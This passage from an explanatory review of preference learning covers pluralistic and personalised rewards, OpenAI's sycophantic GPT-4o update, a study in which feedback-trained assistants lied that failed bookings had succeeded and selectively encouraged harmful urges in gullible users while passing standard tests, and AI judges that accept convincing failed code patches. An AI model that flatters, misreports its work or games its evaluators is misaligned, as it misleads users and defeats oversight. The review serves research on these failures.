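The rewards in such a set may not correspond to real people, since many different populations can produce the same vote shares. Developers also can't easily exclude extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that removing outliers does limited damage to calibration, but their threshold for an outlier is at least twice the rate at which the best single reward disagrees with raters. In MultiPref, the majority's answer gets an average of 63% of the votes, so even the best reward disagrees with raters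 37% of the time. A reward could therefore contradict 74% of raters' choices there without counting as an outlier.

### Response times in a mixed population

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to estimate the average preference of an anonymous group whose members have different preferences. The method relies on the drift-diffusion model, in which people with stronger preferences decide faster.

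In the earlier example, 60% of people prefer A by 3 units and 40% prefer B by 6. Their votes look the same as those of a population in which everyone slightly prefers A, but their response times differ. If everyone has a caution of 0.5, the larger group takes 0.15 units of time on average and the smaller group takes 0.08, while people in the uniform population average 0.25 whichever answer they choose. Quick votes for B therefore reveal the minority's stronger preference.

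The method first estimates the caution that all raters share, mainly from the fastest responses. It then converts each vote into an estimate of preference strength, positive for A and negative for B, using a formula that gives fast votes more weight. Finally, it averages these estimates, or fits them to the answers' features if people judged different pairs. Echenique and colleagues prove that this average approaches the true average as votes accumulate, even if each person votes only once. In principle, this removes the loss of average utility that Gölz and colleagues showed is unavoidable with anonymous choices alone.

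The proof holds only if everyone is equally cautious. Someone who prefers B by only 3 units but has a caution of 0.3 decides in 0.07 units of time on average, faster than the people who prefer it by 6. The method would wrongly count this person's haste as a strong preference.

Echenique and colleagues ran simulations and also tested their method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They fitted each person's preferences separately, averaged them, and tried to recover that average from anonymous votes. With 5,000 votes, the estimate from choices alone was about 6.5 degrees from the target, and adding response times reduced the error to about 3.6 degrees. Both estimates are close, but the experiment involved no language model or trained policy. ResponseRank's poor results with crowdworkers' response times suggest that it will be harder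 to recover average preferences from judgments of chatbot answers.

### The dispute over personal rewards

The evidence for these methods is uneven:

| Method | Information needed | Raters | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGPO | Rater identities and several votes per pair | Real | Language policy, by overall win rate in most tests |
| Distributional preference learning | Choices only | Real, with two sets of instructions | Reward model |
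| Ordinal probabilistic reward model | Choices, with optional quality labels | Partly GPT-4 | Reward model |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Which choices share a rater | Simulated | Language policy, for both groups |
| Variational preference learning | A few choices from each user | Simulated | Simulated robot policies; reward model for language |
| Pairwise-calibrated rewards | Several votes per pair | Real in three of four datasets | Set of reward models |
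| Response times | Choices and their timing | Real and simulated | Estimate of average preferences |

None of these experiments trained a language-model policy on real people's conflicting preferences and then checked whether each group was better served, so they do not settle the argument over personal rewards.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that a pooled reward suits an average user who may not exist. Someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and tone gets answers that don't suit them in any of the three. Most people can differ from the majority in at least one respect. If 60% share the majority's taste on each of three unrelated matters, only 22% share it on all three. Personalisation could help people with minority tastes without making answers worse for the majority. Gârbacea cites gains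 of 15–30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language tasks.

One objection is that developers have too little data about each person. Gârbacea replies that a system can adapt from a few examples, choose informative questions and store a small set of adjustments for each user instead of a whole model. The experiments with simulated users support this only for simple populations. Two types of people are easy to tell apart. Even if 20% of a person's answers went against their type, the majority of five answers would identify the type correctly 94% of the time. Real tastes don't fall into such clear types, and Chen and colleagues found that information about a person barely improved predictions of their choices in the PRISM data.

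Personal rewards could also encourage flattery, because better-informed raters can't outvote a user who approves of answers that confirm a mistaken belief, as they can when rewards are pooled. Gârbacea also discusses the dangers of manipulation, filter bubbles and systems that lock people into their current values. One reply is that pooled training also influences people, by pushing everyone towards the majority's norms, and that a personalised system can keep factual accuracy the same for everyone and deliberately include other viewpoints. Users may want this, since many would rather not be in a filter bubble.

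In that reply, Gârbacea proposes limits on what a system may adapt to each user. Style, tone and length could vary freely, sensitive topics and questions of value would require safeguards, and standards for accuracy and safety would be the same for everyone. But Hosking and colleagues found that raters noticed fewer factual errors in assertive answers, so a system that adopts a confident tone because a user prefers it may also make its mistakes harder for that user to detect.

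The boundary is also the main answer to concerns about third parties. A reward fitted to one user does not count the interests of anyone else, such as shoppers who read the fake product reviews that the user asked for. Under Gârbacea's proposal, behaviour that affects others follows universal rules, set through open deliberation that people can challenge. This protects third parties but brings back the problem of combining preferences, because people disagree about what counts as harm and the same rules must apply to everyone.

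Personalised answers may also leave people with fewer facts in common. Gârbacea accepts this risk but points to an opposite one, citing a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. Halpern and colleagues prefer a small set of rewards to one per person, partly to avoid echo chambers, and suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested issues.

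Finally, the preferences a system learns may not be stable. Gârbacea replies that preferences about communication style are fairly steady, while others, such as how much risk to accept, should depend on the situation. On this view, the remedy is to model each person better and to build systems that ask the user when they are unsure. In PRISM, preferences about response length did carry over between conversations, but in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, personal models performed much worse for people whose answers were unstable.

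A personal reward is more exposed to random errors than a pooled reward because it averages over one person's answers instead of many people's. A developer could repeat questions to find out which preferences are stable, but repeats use up some of the few answers each user gives. If each user answers eight questions and half of them are repeats, the system learns about only four comparisons.

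## What deployed systems show about user ratings, long tasks and AI judges

Products collect feedback from far more people than any experiment, but their developers have little control over who gives it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April and explained the episode in two posts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

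The second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update combined changes affecting the use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of its data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks these ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

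The model did well in most of OpenAI's automated tests, and the few users who tried it before the release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model. On the night of Sunday 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions, and it started a full rollback the next day.

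The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because OpenAI judged the results partly by thumbs ratings. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in a trial too. OpenAI has since promised to block releases based on testers' impressions, even when user trials look good.

The case shows that a model can please users in a trial and still behave badly enough for its developer to withdraw it within days. It does not establish that the thumbs data caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once and its posts report no comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs reward. OpenAI also lists user feedback among the signals it was monitoring when it recognised the problem, so users' judgments may have helped to reveal the failure as well as contributing to it.

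### Training on simulated thumbs ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Language models played the users, so the experiment had controls that the GPT-4o case lacks, but it didn't involve real people.

In one setting, an assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. The user could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating when the assistant mentioned it. After a few rounds of training, the assistant claimed that the booking had succeeded. Lang and colleagues excluded false reports like this from their analysis of partial observability.

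In another setting, users told a chatbot about harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning these users rewarded encouragement, while the others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them and behave properly with everyone else. It recognised gameable users from background information in the prompt, and the researchers report that it did so even when the prompt didn't call them gullible.

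Developers could easily miss such behaviour. If 2% of users receive harmful answers, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of containing none. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference between the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users and the original model.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, but it improved scores on the standard tests. Using a language model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking.

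The researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, so the experiment cannot show how many real users reward harmful answers. It does show that a small minority of such users can be enough to teach a model to give harmful answers, if the conversation reveals who they are. The risk is usually lower with hired raters, because a model normally has no information about the rater who will judge it and can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

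### Who rates in a product

Users choose whether to rate, so the ratings may not represent all users. Suppose two versions of a chatbot each satisfy 80% of users, and 10% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. With the first version, 2% of satisfied users also leave one, so 44% of ratings are positive. The second version has a warmer tone that prompts 4% of satisfied users to rate it, which raises the positive share to 62%. A developer who trained on these ratings would reward the warmer tone, although the two versions satisfy the same share of users.

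A rating also takes only a click, and nobody checks whether the user could judge the answer. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, acknowledge that users are in some respects the best judges of answers to their own questions. But the usual quality checks can't be used on them, because a platform cannot assign them questions with known answers or require them to judge the same pair twice.

Cai and Li propose showing users two answers from models of different strength. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often than not, while careless users choose at random. In their formula,

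P(user chooses the stronger model) = ½ + η(μ − ½)

where μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.7, a user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time has an attentiveness of 0.5. The algorithm starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across users, estimates each user's η from their choices, updates the guess and repeats. The developer then trains only on choices from attentive users.

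The choices alone cannot determine both μ and η. A rate of 60% fits a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 and a mostly careless one with μ = 1 and η = 0.2 equally well. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few tens of comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts. With 50 such comparisons and a true μ of 0.7, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, a third of the gap between attentive and random choices. Each user also has to make many comparisons, because after 20 the standard error of a user's own rate is still about 11 points.

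The method measures only attention, and only if users share the same tastes. Someone who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look careless, much as RGPO treats a rater with minority tastes as unreliable. The method would also count a user as attentive if they always chose the stronger model for its confident tone.

Developers have more options with hired raters. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of monitoring them. An expert can judge the same items, but a careful rater may disagree with the expert because their preferences differ. Alternatively, raters can judge the same items twice to show whether their choices are consistent, though this misses mistakes they make both times. Suppose a careful rater matches the expert on 75% of items and repeats their own choices on 90%, while a careless rater scores 50% on both checks. The gap between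 the two raters is 25 points on the first check and 40 on the second, so the developer needs fewer than half as many repeats as expert judgments to tell them apart.

The developer can also link pay to the results. Liu and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with the score. They measure the developer's loss under each scheme relative to an ideal in which it could observe quality directly. By their formulas, checking 400 items instead of 100 cuts this loss to about a quarter of its original size under steadily rising pay, but only to about 44% under a threshold bonus. Neither scheme can be used with users who volunteer ratings without pay.

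### How much of an agent's work people review

The work that people have to judge has also grown. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors watched clips of one or two seconds. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, now measures models by their time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on tasks with checkable answers.

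The exact figure is uncertain. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) estimates that a systematic error as large as the variation between people would shift time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The horizon measures how long a person takes to do the work, which may be much longer than checking it takes. But a model fails half the tasks at its horizon, so reviewers cannot safely assume that the work is right.

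Software projects provide the best evidence on how people review AI agents' work, because they record the reviews of each pull request (a proposed change to the code). *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and only 16% had a review by a person. The study also compared AI-written and human-written pull requests within the same projects.

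| Recorded review | AI-written (9,616) | Human-written (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 35% |
| AI only | 41% | 35% |
| AI and human | 24% | 14% |
| Human only | 6% | 17% |

In these projects, people took part in reviewing AI-written requests about as often as human-written ones (30% and 31%), but they wrote a smaller share of the review comments on the AI-written requests (28%, compared with 44%). About a quarter of their comments on AI-written requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on human-written ones.

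These records do not show how much code anyone read. A reviewer can read every line without commenting, or approve a change without reading it. The researchers also counted short remarks such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review.

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of the 322 who answered a question about the focus of their reviews, 71% said it had shifted towards higher-level concerns, such as a change's design and purpose, and 14% disagreed. Developers also said the larger volume of code led to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help with reviews did not report less difficulty keeping up, although overloaded developers may have been more likely to adopt it.

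Only about 9% of the developers Newman and colleagues contacted responded, and their accounts cannot establish that AI agents caused the change. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in projects without agents, so something other than an agent's arrival in a project seems to be making reviews shallower.

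Houck (2026) reports in *What are code reviews even for?* that the average size of the code changes people submitted at Meta grew by 106% in a year, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures cover similar changes, each developer now produces about three times as much code for others to review.

### Which human limits automatic judges remove

Software can do some of the judging instead. An automatic check, such as a program's tests, costs little to run and isn't affected by fatigue. But people decide what to test, and training can produce a model that exploits whatever they leave out, as happened in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues.

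When a task has no definite answer, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or a model applies to each output. A rubric splits one difficult judgment into several easier ones and makes the standard explicit. But someone has to choose and weight the criteria. A rubric can also replace people's own preferences with a rule, as a strict guideline for raters can.

A language model can also act as the judge. It can read a long record without losing patience, but it judges only what the developer shows it. It may also have trouble with the same material as people, since the models Nakamura and colleagues tested struggled with the same texts as human raters. Models are worse than people at judging some open-ended work. When METR had models score philosophical arguments, the models fell short of human performance, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon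 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### How often AI judges accept failed work

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, studied records of four web agents that experts had labelled as successes or failures. On average, 14 AI judges wrongly accepted 12.4% of failures on tasks that no other agent had solved, and 23–26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved. Failures on solvable tasks may look more convincing because they come closer to success. But the gap shrank by about half when Li accounted for differences between agents and between task sources.

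The finding for web agents is not a general rule about AI judges, because the pattern was reversed for software. Li had three AI judges assess patches, or proposed code changes, that 35 coding agents had written for 250 real software issues. The project's own tests showed which patches worked. The judges accepted failed patches at an estimated rate 38 to 48 percentage points lower on issues that every other agent had solved than on issues that no other agent had solved.

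The judges also accepted many more failures here. They saw the issue and the patch but could not run the code. The table shows the median agent's rates and the average error when Li used the judges to compare 20 pairs of agent versions.

| Judge | Failed patches accepted | Working patches rejected | Error in comparing versions | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% | 3.3 points | 20.3 points |
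| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% | 2.9 points | 21.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% | 5.1 points | 16.5 points |

If a developer used GPT-5 mini's verdicts as a reward, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, working patches would receive 0.87 on average and failed ones 0.66. Training would still favour working patches, but a policy could also increase its reward a lot by making its failed patches more convincing.

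In both settings, the judges accepted failures by stronger agents more often. On the same software issues, they accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the weaker half. Li found the same pattern with eight versions of a second coding system. The agents also differed in other ways, so this does not prove that improving an agent makes its failures more convincing. To test whether an agent's closing message about its own work misled the judges, Li showed it to them in only some cases. Seeing the message did not detectably make them accept failed patches more often.

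A developer who uses an AI judge to compare two versions of an agent can therefore conclude that the agent has improved when its failures have only become more convincing. When one agent moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a higher-effort configuration, the share of issues it solved fell by 0.4 points as measured by the tests, but rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points based on the verdicts of two of the judges.

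Correcting the new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version made the estimates much worse, as the last column of the table shows. Suppose that both versions solve 60% of issues and that the judge accepts 87% of working patches, 66% of the old version's failed patches and 74% of the new version's. The judged success rate rises from 78.6% to 81.8%, a false gain of 3.2 points. To correct the new score using the old error rates, the developer subtracts 0.66 and divides by 0.87 − 0.66 = 0.21. The result is 75.2%, a false gain of 15.2 points over the old version's 60%.

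Some organisations rely on even less independent judges. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by an AI code review vendor. In it, 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code the same agents had written. Li's evidence on whether judges favour their own model family is mixed. In the web tasks, one Claude judge accepted Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures, while a Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often.

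Li recommends using tests or expert labels to audit a sample of current outputs from both versions. An AI judge's verdicts on the remaining outputs can make the estimate more precise. For the coding agents, with 80 labelled tasks, these verdicts narrowed the margin of error by only 5%, about as much as labelling nine more tasks would have.
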